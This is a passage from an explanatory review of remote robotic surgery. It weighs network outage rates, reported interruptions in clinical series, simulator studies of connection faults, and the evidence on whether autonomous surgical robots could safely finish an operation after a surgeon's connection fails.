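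If 1% of each line's downtime comes from a cause that disables both, these shared failures alone add up to 5.3 minutes a year. That is ten times the downtime from coincidental failures, and it uses up the entire allowance. If the shared portion is 10%, the pair is down for about 53 minutes a year.

Causes that can make both connections fail at once are easy to overlook. Two telephone companies may run their fibre through the same duct, where one digger can cut both cables. Both lines may also rely on the same power supply or the same box in the operating room.

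Switching between lines seems to be the easier part. It worked well in the pig experiments described in *Construction of redundant communications to enhance safety against communication interruptions*, even though only one of the two lines had guaranteed capacity. *Ensuring communication redundancy and establishing a telementoring system for robotic telesurgery* reports that a team can combine lines from several carriers. Using different carriers reduces the risk of a shared fault, provided someone checks where the cables run.

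The network is also only one part of the system. Rocha, Araujo and colleagues modelled the availability of a whole remote-surgery system and found the least downtime, 10.6 hours, when the surgeon and patient were in the same hospital. Over a year, that would be about 99.88% uptime, far below the network standard. Some of that downtime would also stop an ordinary robotic operation, and autonomy would not help if the robot itself had failed.

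### The randomised trial

The best clinical evidence comes from the trial by Wang and colleagues, which ran at five Chinese hospitals from December 2023 to June 2024. The researchers screened 381 patients and randomised 72. Nine withdrew, and most of them chose a da Vinci robot instead. Of the rest, 32 had remote surgery (17 prostate removals and 15 partial kidney removals) and 31 had local robotic surgery.

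The average network round trip ranged from 20.1 milliseconds on the shortest route, between Hefei and Beijing, to 47.5 on the longest, between Urumqi and Beijing. Operations lost an average of 0 to 1.5 video frames, depending on the route. The surgeons completed all 32 remote operations without switching to local control, and the paper reports no interruptions. The only technical failure was in the local group, where a piece of equipment crushed one of the robot's cables before the patient was ready for anaesthesia. The manufacturer took two days to supply a new cable, and the patient had the operation a day later.

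Having no conversions in 32 operations is statistically compatible with a true conversion rate of up to about 9%. The remote operations took a median of about two and a half hours each, or roughly 80 hours in total. A network with 99.9% uptime and one-minute outages would have failed about five times in 80 hours, so the trial's network was probably better than that. With 99.99% uptime and outages of the same length, there would have been about a 62% chance of no outage. A trial of this size therefore cannot show whether a network meets the 99.999% standard.

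### Interruptions in other published operations

*Early clinical experience with the Toumai robotic system in general surgery* (Brucchi, Stanco and colleagues, 2026) reviews two smaller series from China that also describe how well their connections worked. In one, surgeons removed all or part of the stomach from 27 patients 15 km away. The total delay averaged 226 milliseconds, within the consensus limit but above the ideal, and the network accounted for only 32 milliseconds of that. In the other, surgeons removed 20 gallbladders over a distance of 70 km. During one operation, a three-second loss of signal put the robot on standby. The only conversion in that series was because of severe inflammation and scar tissue.

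The best-documented outage occurred in the series of remote liver operations between Wuhan and Guiyang. According to *Feasibility and safety of remote robotic hepatectomy*, an anaesthetist accidentally moved the network equipment while the surgeon was removing lymph nodes near the liver. The system sounded an alarm at once. The local team watched the abdomen, drew back all the instruments and got ready to take over, while engineers in the two cities made a video call on their phones to find the fault. The paper says the interruption lasted about three minutes in one passage and within four minutes in another. The patient went home after nine days.

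In the Brazilian series *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system*, a cable failed during one prostate operation. The bedside surgeon completed the last ten minutes, and the patient went home the next day. During a hysterectomy, the patient's hospital briefly lost power, but a backup supply kept the robot and the network running.

*The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* reports no network failures in operations between Shanghai and Kuwait, even though latency reached 197 milliseconds. *Pioneering telesurgery in gynecology* describes a hysterectomy between two Belgian hospitals over a standard network connection. The only connection problem was poor sound, although the remote surgeon felt slightly less in control than usual.

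| Operations | Number | Interruptions reported | How the interruption ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate and kidney, randomised trial | 32 | None | |
| Stomach, China | 27 | None | |
| Gallbladder, China | 20 | One, 3 seconds | No conversion for network reasons |
| Liver, Wuhan to Guiyang | 6 | One, 3 to 4 minutes | Remote surgeon resumed |
| Five procedures, Brazil | 5 | One, lasting until the end | Bedside surgeon finished |
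| Prostate and kidney, Shanghai to Kuwait | 5 | None | |
| Hysterectomy, Belgium | 1 | None | |

Together, these series contain three interruptions in 96 operations, or about 3%. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 9%. The surgeons operated for roughly 200 hours and lost about 14 minutes to interruptions, mostly in Brazil, where the remote surgeon could not finish the operation. Uptime was therefore about 99.9%, and downtime was around a hundred times what the standard allows.

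This estimate is crude. Leaving out the Brazilian operation would cut the downtime by about three-quarters. The series are also not a random sample, and an operation with an outage may attract more attention than one without. On the other hand, most of these teams had dedicated lines and engineers standing by, which a small rural hospital might not have.

The two longer interruptions began at the patient's hospital, as did the cable failure in the trial's local group. Because the Brazilian fault was in a local cable, the network could have met the 99.999% standard while the surgeon had no control of the robot. Hospitals could probably prevent some of these failures cheaply with locking connectors, cable covers and a spare cable.

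The case for autonomy depends heavily on whether the true rate of interruptions is nearer 0.18% or 3%. Suppose bridging software falsely detects a lost connection, and moves the robot on its own, once in 1,000 operations (an invented figure). At 0.18%, there would be fewer than two real interruptions for every false one, and many hospitals might reasonably prefer a robot that just stops. At 3%, there would be 30 real interruptions for every false one, so the software would have many more chances to help.

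Autonomy might not have helped in any of the three recorded cases. The interruption during gallbladder surgery lasted three seconds. In Guiyang, the local team moved the instruments to safety, which is roughly what good bridging software is designed to do. In Brazil, a capable surgeon was already at the bedside.

### How much goes unreported

The liver paper's abstract calls the network connection "smooth" and omits that it failed in one of six operations, which is reported in the results. The paper counts that operation as a success because the surgeon completed it remotely with the robot. Under the success criteria in the trial by Wang and colleagues, an operation with an outage would also count as a success unless the outage led to a conversion, an injury, a postponement or a departure from the planned steps.

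Technical measurements can miss outages as well. *Feasibility and safety of remote robotic hepatectomy* reports no lost video frames in any of its operations, even though the connection was down for about three minutes in one of them. The software apparently did not count frames lost while the whole link was down. The paper's jitter measurements do show a disturbance in the sixth operation, with a peak of 129 milliseconds against less than 1 millisecond most of the time. The randomised trial used the same make of robot, so a low frame-loss figure there is weak evidence that no interruption happened.

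Outside researchers can check the trial because the team published its latency and frame-loss records for every remote operation, along with the clinical data and statistical code, as *Data and statistical codes for: Reliability of urological telesurgery* (2025). Most series report much less. In the Brazilian operations, the surgeon read one latency figure from the console at the end of each procedure. The team logged video freezes and losses of control as they occurred, but kept no continuous record of jitter or packet loss.

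The table of earlier operations in Fong and colleagues has columns for conversions and complications but none for interruptions. It covers about 175 remote operations, counting the randomised trial as 32 operations rather than the 72 patients listed. For the Baltimore–Rome series, it has the entry "5: Not possible" beside the total of 17 procedures, with no explanation. A failed connection is one possible reason. The table leaves out the liver series from Guiyang and the five Brazilian operations.

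Adding more papers to the count would not fix this, partly because some describe the same patients. *Implementation and preliminary clinical application of a robotic thoracic telesurgery program* reports two chest operations, both without interruption. They took place between the same two hospitals as the five Brazilian operations and are probably among those five.

Fong and colleagues recommend recording every remote operation in a registry, which "could capture" data on network performance. Requiring these data would be more useful. For each interruption, the registry should record when it began, how long it lasted, which part failed and what the instruments were doing. Otherwise, surgeons could perform thousands more operations and still not know how often a robot stops while holding a vessel.

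### What happened when researchers broke the connection on purpose

Nobody can ethically cut a surgeon's connection at random during an operation on a patient, so the controlled evidence comes from simulators. Zhang and colleagues built a program called NetFI to drop or delay packets between the console and a simulated robot.

The participants were 15 engineering graduate students, none of them surgeons. They first practised the peg-transfer exercise until they could complete it on a good connection. Each then did 12 trials of six transfers. Three trials used a normal connection, and the other nine tested packet loss, delay and complete interruption at three levels each. The researchers randomised the order of the trials and reviewed the videos for errors, such as dropped pegs, collisions and repeated attempts at the same movement.

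| Connection | Average time per transfer (seconds) | Errors per set of about 90 transfers | Transfers completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 22.1 | 14 | 99.6% |
| 50% packet loss in short bursts | 36.2 | 34 | 95.5% |
| 500-millisecond delay | 47.9 | 75 | 92.2% |
| Interruptions of up to 3 seconds, 10% loss | 28.9 | 17 | 100% |
| Interruptions of up to 1 second, 30% loss | 47.4 | 67 | 95.5% |
| Interruptions of up to 2 seconds, 50% loss | 64.3 | 37 | 97.7% |

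Complete interruptions slowed the students far more than scattered packet loss did. At 50% loss, a transfer took 64.3 seconds with interruptions and 36.2 seconds with short bursts of loss. When only scattered packets are missing, the instrument still roughly follows the hand, and the person can correct it.

Interruptions of up to one second caused nearly twice as many errors as interruptions of up to two seconds, although they took up less of the time. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the shorter gaps were unpredictable, coming and going too quickly for people to plan around them. They also observed that people moved more cautiously when the connection was very bad. A connection with higher uptime can therefore be more dangerous if it encourages a surgeon to keep working through constant small gaps.

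Movements in which a grasper had to reach a target lost the most time. Under the worst interruptions, the first approach to the peg went from 6.0 to 17.4 seconds, and carrying the peg to its new pole went from 3.5 to 10.2. The right grasper's approach to the peg for the mid-air handover slowed the most, both in seconds and in proportion, going from 5.6 to 20.2 seconds, more than three and a half times as long. Lifting the peg and withdrawing the grasper took nearly three times as long, but this added only a few seconds because both movements are short.

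More skilled students coped better with interruptions. The researchers divided the students into three groups by their performance on a normal connection. Under the worst interruptions, the least skilled group pressed the clutch pedal 44 times per trial, up from 14, while the most skilled group pressed it 12 times, up from 4. The least skilled group also made significantly more errors as the connection got worse. Experienced surgeons might do better still, but we can't tell from this study.

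The students filled out one workload questionnaire after finishing each type of fault, so the ratings don't distinguish mild interruptions from severe ones. Delay and interruptions were associated with more frustration, effort and physical demand. Students who took longer tended to report more frustration, but the correlation was modest (0.37).

The students in Zhang and colleagues' experiment could react to the faults as they happened, whereas Roodabeh and Alemzadeh calculated path errors from recordings. But Zhang and colleagues disturbed only the commands, so the students always had a perfect picture. A surgeon in a complete outage would lose both, so the experiment probably understates the effect of such an outage. No interruption lasted longer than three seconds, so the experiment is good evidence about unstable connections but almost none about outages lasting several minutes.

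### Wired connections and private 5G

Before operating on patients, the Brazilian team tested its robot on models in 28 sessions, each with a different surgeon. *Feasibility of robotic telesurgery over wired and private 5 G networks* (Artifon, Kfouri and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 surgeons used a wired connection and five used a connection that included a private 5G link. The two hospitals were about 5 km apart. Each surgeon moved objects, dissected a model and stitched.

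The 5G link was slower and less steady than the wired connection. Its median latency was 32.4 milliseconds, compared with 12.0, and its median jitter was 30.8, compared with 6.8. Packet loss was negligible on both.

All five surgeons on 5G completed every task, while five of the 23 on the wired connection failed the dissection and three did the stitching imperfectly. This doesn't show that 5G is better, because even at the wired connection's failure rate for the dissection, five surgeons in a row would succeed about 29% of the time. The team also did not assign surgeons at random, and all the 5G sessions took place on the last afternoon. For the later operations on patients, the team chose the wired connection because it performed more predictably.

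The comparison is weak evidence about public mobile networks. The 5G link covered only part of the route, on the surgeon's side, and the robot system was its only user. On a public network, nearby users share the capacity, so congestion could make the connection much less reliable.

Four of the 28 surgeons reported some loss of control, and three of them said they fully regained it. That is 14% of sessions, far more than in the clinical series, but the paper does not report how long these episodes lasted, what caused them or which connection the surgeons were using. The team measured the network about every five minutes, which was too infrequent to provide these details reliably. A one-minute outage would have had only a one-in-five chance of coinciding with a measurement.

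### Separating the kinds of harm

A bad connection can harm a patient by making the surgeon slower and less accurate, leaving an instrument frozen in a dangerous position, or prolonging the anaesthetic. Researchers have measured the effect on surgeons' speed and accuracy quite well in simulators but hardly at all in patients. In the trial by Wang and colleagues, the median operation took 151.5 minutes remotely and 135.0 locally. After adjustment, the difference was about 14 minutes, but the uncertainty ranged from 25 minutes shorter to 30 minutes longer. Blood loss was the same. Latency in the trial was so low that a large effect would have been surprising, and we can learn little from the result about operating at the consensus limit of 300 milliseconds.

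No published study appears to have measured injury from a frozen instrument. The Guiyang outage is little help here, because the local team drew the instruments back. Researchers could test this directly in anaesthetised pigs by stopping the robot at random points, including while it is gripping or stitching tissue, leaving it still for different lengths of time and examining the tissue afterwards. They could repeat the test with software that moves the instruments to a safe position before stopping. Until someone does this, claims that stopping is dangerous or that it is usually harmless rest mainly on surgical judgement.

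The harm from longer anaesthesia is easier to estimate, at least for short outages. The operation in Guiyang took 280 minutes, so an interruption of three or four minutes made up little more than 1% of it. Such a short delay is unlikely to matter to most patients. A long search for the fault followed by a conversion could add much more time, but none of these series reports how much anaesthetic time interruptions added.

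None of the three patients with a recorded interruption was reported injured by it. Three is a very small sample, though. Even if interruptions seriously harmed half of all patients, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all three escaped harm. The timing in Guiyang may also have been lucky. According to *Feasibility and safety of remote robotic hepatectomy*, most bleeding in liver surgery happens while the surgeon is cutting through the liver, but the anaesthetist moved the equipment while the surgeon was removing lymph nodes.

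## Whether a robot can finish an operation that a surgeon began

To finish an operation after an outage, a robot has to perform the remaining steps on living tissue, starting from wherever the surgeon stopped. Researchers have made a lot of progress on automating the steps but have hardly tested whether a robot can take over from a surgeon partway through an operation.

### Stitching bowel in live pigs

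The best-known early results came from the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, or STAR, which sews two ends of bowel together. It did this in a live pig in 2016, but only through a large incision, according to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*. The review *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that a 2022 keyhole version, tested in four live pigs, placed the needle and spaced the stitches more consistently than expert surgeons. STAR still needed second attempts, and *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer* reports that it placed about 66% of stitches correctly the first time in live animals.

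STAR's ability to rejoin bowel would be useful in an outage, but it depended on preparation. The robot located the tissue using markers that show up in near-infrared light, and planned its stitches on a three-dimensional image. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* describes STAR's software as a hand-crafted state machine, a fixed set of situations with a programmed response to each. A robot of this kind could take over from a surgeon only if the team had marked the right tissue beforehand.

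### How SRT-H works

In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced the hand-written rules with software that learns by imitating people. The software, called the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT-H), has two levels. One model, the planner, gives instructions in ordinary language, and another turns them into movements. The researchers used it with a da Vinci robot to clip and cut the tubes of pig gallbladders outside the animals' bodies.

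Every three seconds, the planner uses the five latest endoscope pictures to predict the next step, such as "place second clip on left tube". It also predicts whether the robot needs to correct itself and, if so, how, for example by moving one gripper away from the camera. If it predicts that a correction is needed, the second model receives the correction instruction; otherwise, it receives the next step. The second model combines this instruction with pictures from the endoscope and from cameras on the robot's wrists to generate about two seconds of movement.

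The project page, also titled *SRT-H* (2025), has a video in which the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once. The planner raises the flag and issues a correction, and the applier then goes around only one tube. In other footage, the applier overshoots or the grasper misses the gallbladder, and the robot recovers in the same way. People can also correct the robot aloud, and DOTmed gives the example "move the left arm a bit to the left".

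To train the two models, the team recorded about 17 hours of people operating the robot on 34 specimens. They divided the recordings into roughly 16,000 labelled clips, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, although the project page gives 18,000 demonstrations. With 16,000 clips, the average length is just under four seconds. In some demonstrations, the operator deliberately missed a grasp or misaligned the grippers, then showed how to recover.

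The researchers then tested SRT-H on eight gallbladders it had not seen before. It completed all 17 steps on all eight, with nobody guiding its movements. The planner chose the right next step 97% of the time and was right about whether a correction was needed 95% of the time. It picked the right correction out of 18 possible ones only 70% of the time. The planner reassesses after three seconds and can change its instruction, so the 70% figure is less alarming than it would be if the robot followed each instruction for long.

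This probably explains how SRT-H avoided the compounding errors of older systems. In the peg-transfer system built by Rahman and colleagues, each step failed about 2% of the time. At that rate, a robot would complete 17 steps about 71% of the time, and eight gallbladders in a row only about 6% of the time. So the eight successes are fairly good evidence that SRT-H succeeds at more than 98% of steps, at least on specimens like these.

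In a preliminary comparison, SRT-H moved its instruments more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took nearly 41% longer. The team had modified the instruments to mimic clipping and cutting without doing either, so that the robot and the surgeon could work on the same tissue. The extra time matters little in an outage, because a sequence that takes a surgeon five minutes would take the robot about seven, much less time than most patients would wait for a surgeon to arrive from another hospital.

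### What the eight gallbladders left out

SRT-H did not remove a gallbladder from a body. It did not make or close the incisions, dissect the tissue that hides the duct and artery, or free the gallbladder from the liver. A person also loaded new clips and swapped the clip applier for the cutter while the robot paused. The robot would still need someone to do this during an outage, though a nurse could do it instead of a surgeon.

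The pig organs in the trial did not bleed or move with breathing. The researchers added red dye to imitate blood, and the robot still performed well although it had not trained on that appearance. Unlike the dye, which only changed the tissue's colour, real bleeding fills the space, hides its source and gets worse while the robot works. Newser's *Pig-Organ Trial Suggests AI Robot Surgeons Are Coming* reports that the British robotic-surgery expert John McGrath called the results impressive but thought clinical use was still a long way off.

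Breathing moves the organ and also the points where the instruments enter the body. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes how a surgeon controlled humanoid robots that removed the gallbladders of two live pigs. These points shifted as the animals breathed and the robots' bases drifted slightly. A surgeon adjusts to this without much thought, but software has to measure it or learn it from recordings of living animals.

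Another limit is that the instructions identify the cystic duct by its position, as the "left tube." *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which evaluates software for the same gallbladder tasks, counts the first clip as successfully placed if the applier closes around the left tube and the clip stays on when the applier opens. Position may be enough to tell the tubes apart on a prepared specimen, but identifying the cystic duct in an inflamed patient can be the hardest part of the operation, and a robot could place a perfect clip on the wrong tube.

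### Live rabbits and human eyes

In the newest live-animal result, from September 2026, Yee, Oh and colleagues trained a robot to remove a rabbit's appendix, cutting with electric current (*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*). The robot completed the removal in three of four live animals. To the researchers' knowledge, this was the first time learned software had activated such a tool in a living body.

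The team collected its training data without a robot. Surgeons operated on four rabbits using ordinary keyhole tools fitted with small sensors that recorded the tools' movements. This produced 849 usable demonstrations, totaling 135 minutes. Hospitals perform far more keyhole surgery by hand than by robot, so the method could eventually supply much more training data than da Vinci recordings alone.

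On the day of the test, a surgeon placed the instruments in each of four other rabbits, checked their position against the demonstrations and handed over control. In three of them, the robot then grasped the appendix, lifted it, brought in the second instrument and cut. It was in control for 34 seconds in one rabbit and 15 to 17 seconds in the other two, with three to five seconds of current in each. In the fourth, a safety limit stopped the robot at the handover and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the following week of observation.

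This is a real advance over work on dead tissue, but the robot did only a small part of each operation. The four phases don't include tying off the stump, which surgeons normally do in humans. The surgeon also pressed a key to tell the robot which phase it was in, and could take back control at any moment.

Surgeons have begun to use partly autonomous robots on people. Krader's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery* reports that Uday Devgan performed ten robotic cataract operations in October 2025 with a system called Polaris. He controlled the robot throughout five of them. In the other five he combined control with supervision, so the robot must have done some of the work itself, but the article does not specify which steps. It reports excellent vision afterwards and no complications. The eye is in some ways a convenient place to start, because one robotic arm can hold it still and a scanner can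 image its layers during the operation, neither of which is true of a bleeding abdomen.

Devgan expects that a supervising surgeon might one day sit a few feet from the patient or a few thousand miles away. If the surgeon were far away, a lost connection would leave the robot unsupervised, even if it had been operating by itself all along.

Robots are further behind in other parts of surgery, including the removal of kidney tumours. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) counts only three earlier studies in which a robot removed an entire tumour, and one of those used rubber tumours in silicone pads. None of the three addressed how to track the cut while the tissue bends and instruments block the view. In hospitals, surgeons still control the operation, according to Nordqvist's *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*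 (September 2026).

### Taking over in the middle

All of these robots started from a position that someone had prepared. After an outage, the robot would have to continue from wherever the surgeon stopped. One instrument may be holding tissue out of the way at an awkward angle, a swab may cover the part that needs work, and the camera may point at something the surgeon had stopped to check.

In the operation on the fourth rabbit, the robot failed before it touched anything because of the position the surgeon had left it in. A robotic arm can often hold an instrument in the same place with its joints arranged in several different ways. The left arm began in an arrangement that left it little room to move, so the controller stopped it at once. This happened even though the surgeon had planned the handover and checked the position first, which a surgeon who suddenly loses the connection cannot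 do. However, the software could tolerate some differences from the demonstrations, since in two of the three successful operations only four of the six measurements taken at the handover were within the demonstrated range.

Even with its arms in a good position, the robot needs information about how far the operation has got. Yee and colleagues had built software to recognise the phase of the operation from video. With the camera they used on the live rabbits, its output matched the surgeon's judgement only 24.6% of the time, about as often as random guessing among the four phases would have, so the surgeon supplied the phase instead.

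The mistakes matter because the robot acts on them. In the team's simulator, the robot completed the approach to the tissue in 81% of attempts when it received the correct phase, but in 25% when it relied on the video software to identify the phase. If the software wrongly identifies the tissue as already lifted and secured, the robot may go straight to cutting.

Recognising the stage is probably solvable. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a system that followed the phase, the step and the surgeon's current action through complete operations on living tissue. The system used this information to move the camera, where a mistake gives the surgeon a poor view for a few seconds. A much simpler solution is for the remote surgeon to confirm each new stage with a key press or a spoken word, as the surgeon did for the rabbits. The robot would then already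 have the last confirmed stage when the connection failed.

The surgeon's plan is harder to infer than the stage of the operation. In an example from *Generalized Recognition of Basic Surgical Actions Enables Skill Assessment* (2026), a model analyzes a gallbladder operation in which the duct and artery are clearly exposed. It ranks clipping as the most probable next action, followed by suction and further dissection. That ranking is sensible for an average operation, but a surgeon who has exposed both tubes and not yet clipped them may have noticed a third tube, and would then want to dissect further.

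The robot could already have part of the plan when the connection fails. Throughout the operation, its software could run in the background, predicting each step without acting on it and comparing its predictions with what the surgeon did. If the predictions had been right for the past half hour, there would be some reason to let the robot continue. If the surgeon had departed from them three times in the last two minutes, the robot should probably stop, because something unusual was happening that the software had not accounted for.

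A surgical complication would make it harder for the robot to finish the operation. A vessel may be bleeding when the robot takes over, and the recordings it learned from may contain few such cases, since skilled surgeons don't often cause serious bleeding. SRT-H's deliberate mistakes covered missed grasps and misaligned grippers, which are easy to stage and to undo. Researchers can't tear patients' veins to produce training data, but they could simulate many such injuries and create a smaller number in animals.

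A surgeon who takes over an operation can ask the previous surgeon, the assistant or the anaesthetist what has happened, but the robot may have nobody to ask. SRT-H accepts spoken corrections, but they are useful only if the speaker knows what should happen next. The rabbit robot had to meet five conditions before it could fire the electric current, and one of them depended on an operator's switch. In a hospital without a surgeon, either someone unqualified would have to hold that switch or the engineers would have to remove it.

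### Starting robots from interrupted states

Experiments that start a robot in the middle of a task are rare in surgery. Roodabeh and Alemzadeh interrupted the connection at random points in peg transfers, but measured only how closely the software's path matched a recording. DOTmed reports that the SRT-H team changed the robot's starting position, which tests whether it can handle an unfamiliar arrangement but not whether it can take over a half-finished cut.

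The most systematic evidence comes from general-purpose robots in simulation. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,000 situations in which something went wrong partway through a task, such as a robot losing its grip or knocking an object out of place. The simulator replays the recorded actions up to that moment, then gives control to the software under test, which has to finish the original task with no memory of how the situation arose.

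All the software did worse from disrupted starting positions than from the usual one. On one set of tasks, a system called UnifoLM succeeded 98.83% of the time from the usual position and 48.00% of the time from the disrupted ones. π0.5 did best from the disrupted positions, at 64.40%, although its 94.17% from the usual position was slightly lower than UnifoLM's.

The size of the drop partly reflects how Li and colleagues chose the situations. They tried each one 20 times with existing software and kept it only if between 2 and 18 attempts succeeded, which excluded the easy ones. Many outages would happen during routine steps, when taking over might be much easier for a robot. The change in ranking is more informative because it suggests that a robot's record in operations it starts itself is a poor guide to how well it will take over someone else's.

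Results on another set of tasks were mildly encouraging. Software recovered from its own failures only 15% to 20% of the time, while other software placed in the same situations recovered 58% to 70% of the time. The gap is also partly a selection effect, because the researchers had picked runs in which the original software got stuck. Still, it shows that a controller is not always at a disadvantage when it takes over a scene that another controller created.

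Li and colleagues also tried to improve recovery by returning the robot to a point in the task before things went wrong. A surgical robot could sometimes do the same by withdrawing an instrument or letting go of tissue, but it could not rejoin a severed duct. The benchmark excludes situations with irreversible damage, which are among the most important in surgery.

### What a test of takeovers would need

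In a proper test, surgeons would operate remotely on anaesthetised animals and researchers would cut the connection without warning, because a surgeon who expects to hand over will tidy up first. The robot should get only what it would have in a real outage: the video and commands up to the failure, its own cameras and joint sensors, and help with changing tools. For comparison, a surgeon who had not been watching should take over after the same kinds of interruption in other animals, since a human newcomer would also make mistakes.

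The test has to have the robot operate, because comparing its predictions with recordings can be badly misleading. Yee and colleagues found that when they trained more of the vision model, the robot's predictions matched recorded movements more closely, but the share of simulated attempts in which it pushed or strained dangerously at the entry point rose from 6% to 69%. The version with the smallest prediction error was the most dangerous one in that comparison.

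The same team used a simulator to compare 31 designs. Simulators can screen out poor designs, but they are less useful for estimating how often the robot would fail. The simulator predicted that the chosen design would violate the limit at the entry point in 19% of attempts, but this never happened in 15 sessions with a real robot and a rabbit cadaver. The simulator overestimated this kind of failure, but it could just as easily underestimate failures involving bleeding, which is hard to simulate.

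The researchers would also have to decide in advance what counts as a failure. Completing every step is not enough, because a robot could complete a step by clipping the wrong duct. Examining the animals a week later, as the rabbit team did, would catch leaks that are invisible during the operation. A robot that detects a situation it cannot handle and stops should get a separate score from one that continues and causes an injury. But the results have to include those refusals, because a robot could avoid any recorded failures by refusing every difficult case.

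Then there is the number of takeovers. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of n takeovers without a serious failure, equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate still plausible, known as the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. It is accurate for large n but somewhat too high for small n. For eight successes it gives 37.5%, while the exact figure is 31%. The table uses exact figures.

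| Test | Failures | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix removal in live rabbits | 1 of 4 | 75% |
| SRT-H on pig gallbladders | 0 of 8 | 31% |
| EndoRSI, steering an endoscope | 0 of 21 | 13% |

SRT-H's 100% success rate is therefore compatible with a robot that fails on nearly one gallbladder in three. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% would again take about 300 takeovers without a serious failure. One serious failure would raise the total needed to about 475. The acceptable failure rate depends on how much waiting would harm the patient.

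*EndoRSI* (2026) shows how a perfect score can overstate a robot's ability. Its software steered an endoscope successfully in all 21 attempts on tissue outside the body, and the paper gives a range of 84.5% to 100% for the true success rate. (This is slightly wider than the range in the table because the paper uses a two-sided method.) A novice steering the same system by hand also succeeded in all 21 attempts, so the task was too easy to distinguish a good operator from a beginner. The researchers also made several attempts on each specimen, so the 21 attempts were not independent. For the same reason, thirty takeovers in each of ten pigs would be weaker evidence than one in each of 300.

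Even 300 takeovers could include too few at dangerous moments if the interruptions came at random. Suppose dangerous moments, such as a half-cut duct or a bleeding vein, make up 5% of an operation. Only about 15 of the 300 takeovers would then happen during one. Even with no failures in those 15, the failure rate at such moments could be as high as 18%. Researchers would have to interrupt the surgeon during dangerous steps much more often than random timing would, and report those results separately. To show a failure rate below 5% for each of SRT-H's 17 steps, they would need 59 takeovers per step, or about 1,000 in total.

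The count also applies only to the software that the researchers tested. If they retrain the robot after its 200th takeover, the first 200 may be poor evidence of how the new version performs, because retraining could fix one fault and introduce another. Developers now update this kind of software every few months. They would have to either stop updating it until the test is finished or show that an update had not made takeovers worse. To show that, they would need a large, fixed set of interrupted operations, which nobody has yet collected.

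## Whether a human in the control loop makes surgery safer

Until a robot has passed a test like that, most hospitals will want a human in control of it. But "a human in control" can mean several jobs, and some protect the patient much better than others.

### Four jobs for a human

| Job | What the human does | Example | Can the remote surgeon do it in a complete outage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating | Makes every movement | Today's remote surgery | No |
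| Approving | Confirms each step before the robot takes it | The heart-valve robot in Xiamen, which pauses every few millimetres | No |
| Watching | Lets the robot work and stops it if something goes wrong | ROBODOC, which cuts bone by itself | No |
| Authorising | Agrees beforehand to what the robot may do | A surgeon who allows the robot to finish a stitch if the connection fails | Already done |

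A complete outage stops the remote surgeon from operating, approving and watching. If the surgeon's approval and stop button both depend on the same connection, they fail together, so they are not independent layers of protection. The only human input left is the authorisation the surgeon gave earlier, without knowing what the robot would find.

If the surgeon's commands stop reaching the robot but the video and a separate voice link still work, the surgeon could tell someone in the operating room to press the stop button. Otherwise, the people in the room have to watch the robot and stop it themselves.

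Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2021) argue in *A human in the loop in surgery automation* that as robots become more autonomous, surgeons will operate less and oversee more, and that support staff will remain essential. Their prediction about who will be in the room is probably right, but more hours of oversight don't necessarily prevent more injuries.

### What the people in the room could notice

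A nurse can see the robot's arms from the outside and, in most operating rooms, the camera picture on a screen. That is enough to notice an arm pressing on the patient or a view that suddenly fills with blood. A nurse is much less likely to notice that the robot is about to clip the wrong duct, because the movement looks as smooth as it would on the right duct.

In an experiment reported in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices supervising a mobile robot stepped in earlier than experienced users. Novices relied on visible cues, such as the robot getting stuck near a wall, while experienced users gave the robot time to recover and intervened closer to the point of failure. The effect of expertise was modest, and the experiment did not involve surgery. If surgery followed the same pattern, a nurse would sometimes stop the robot needlessly, which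 does little harm when the patient can wait, but a local surgeon who knew the robot well might wait too long to intervene.

An anaesthetist monitors the patient's blood pressure, heart rate and oxygen levels, and could detect heavy bleeding that nobody can see on the screen. But these signs change only after the patient has lost blood. A patient bleeding at 200 millilitres a minute loses a litre in five minutes, and their blood pressure may not fall clearly until late in that period.

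Even trained staff can miss what is on a monitor. In *Avatar-based versus conventional vital sign display in a central monitor*, anaesthesia staff watched displays covering several patients and then recalled the condition of the two who were critically ill. After ten seconds, they remembered about four more vital signs when the display showed each patient as an animated figure instead of numbers and curves. An anaesthetist in an operating room usually follows only one patient, so would probably miss less.

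The local surgeon is the only person in the room who could both recognise the wrong duct and repair it after a cut. To do so, the surgeon must have been following the operation. According to *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery*, a surgeon at a console cannot see the table, the patient and the team clearly, and the bedside team can make up for this. However, when the console surgeon controls more of the instruments, the bedside team has less to do and can disengage. A local surgeon who has stood by for three uneventful hours may also have disengaged.

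Everyone interviewed for *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* expected the surgeon to be physically present even if the robot did the work. This is a good reason to let patients know who will be in the room, but it isn't evidence about whether the surgeon's presence makes surgery safer.

### What a surgeon's judgement adds

The best argument for human control is that operations go wrong in ways nobody planned for. A surgeon who finds an unexpected third tube near the gallbladder can ask for an X-ray of the bile ducts, call a colleague or abandon the operation. A robot that has learned only to clip and cut has not learned to do any of these. A surgeon can also recognise a complication from several small signs together, such as slightly darker bowel and a remark from the anaesthetist, and change the plan.

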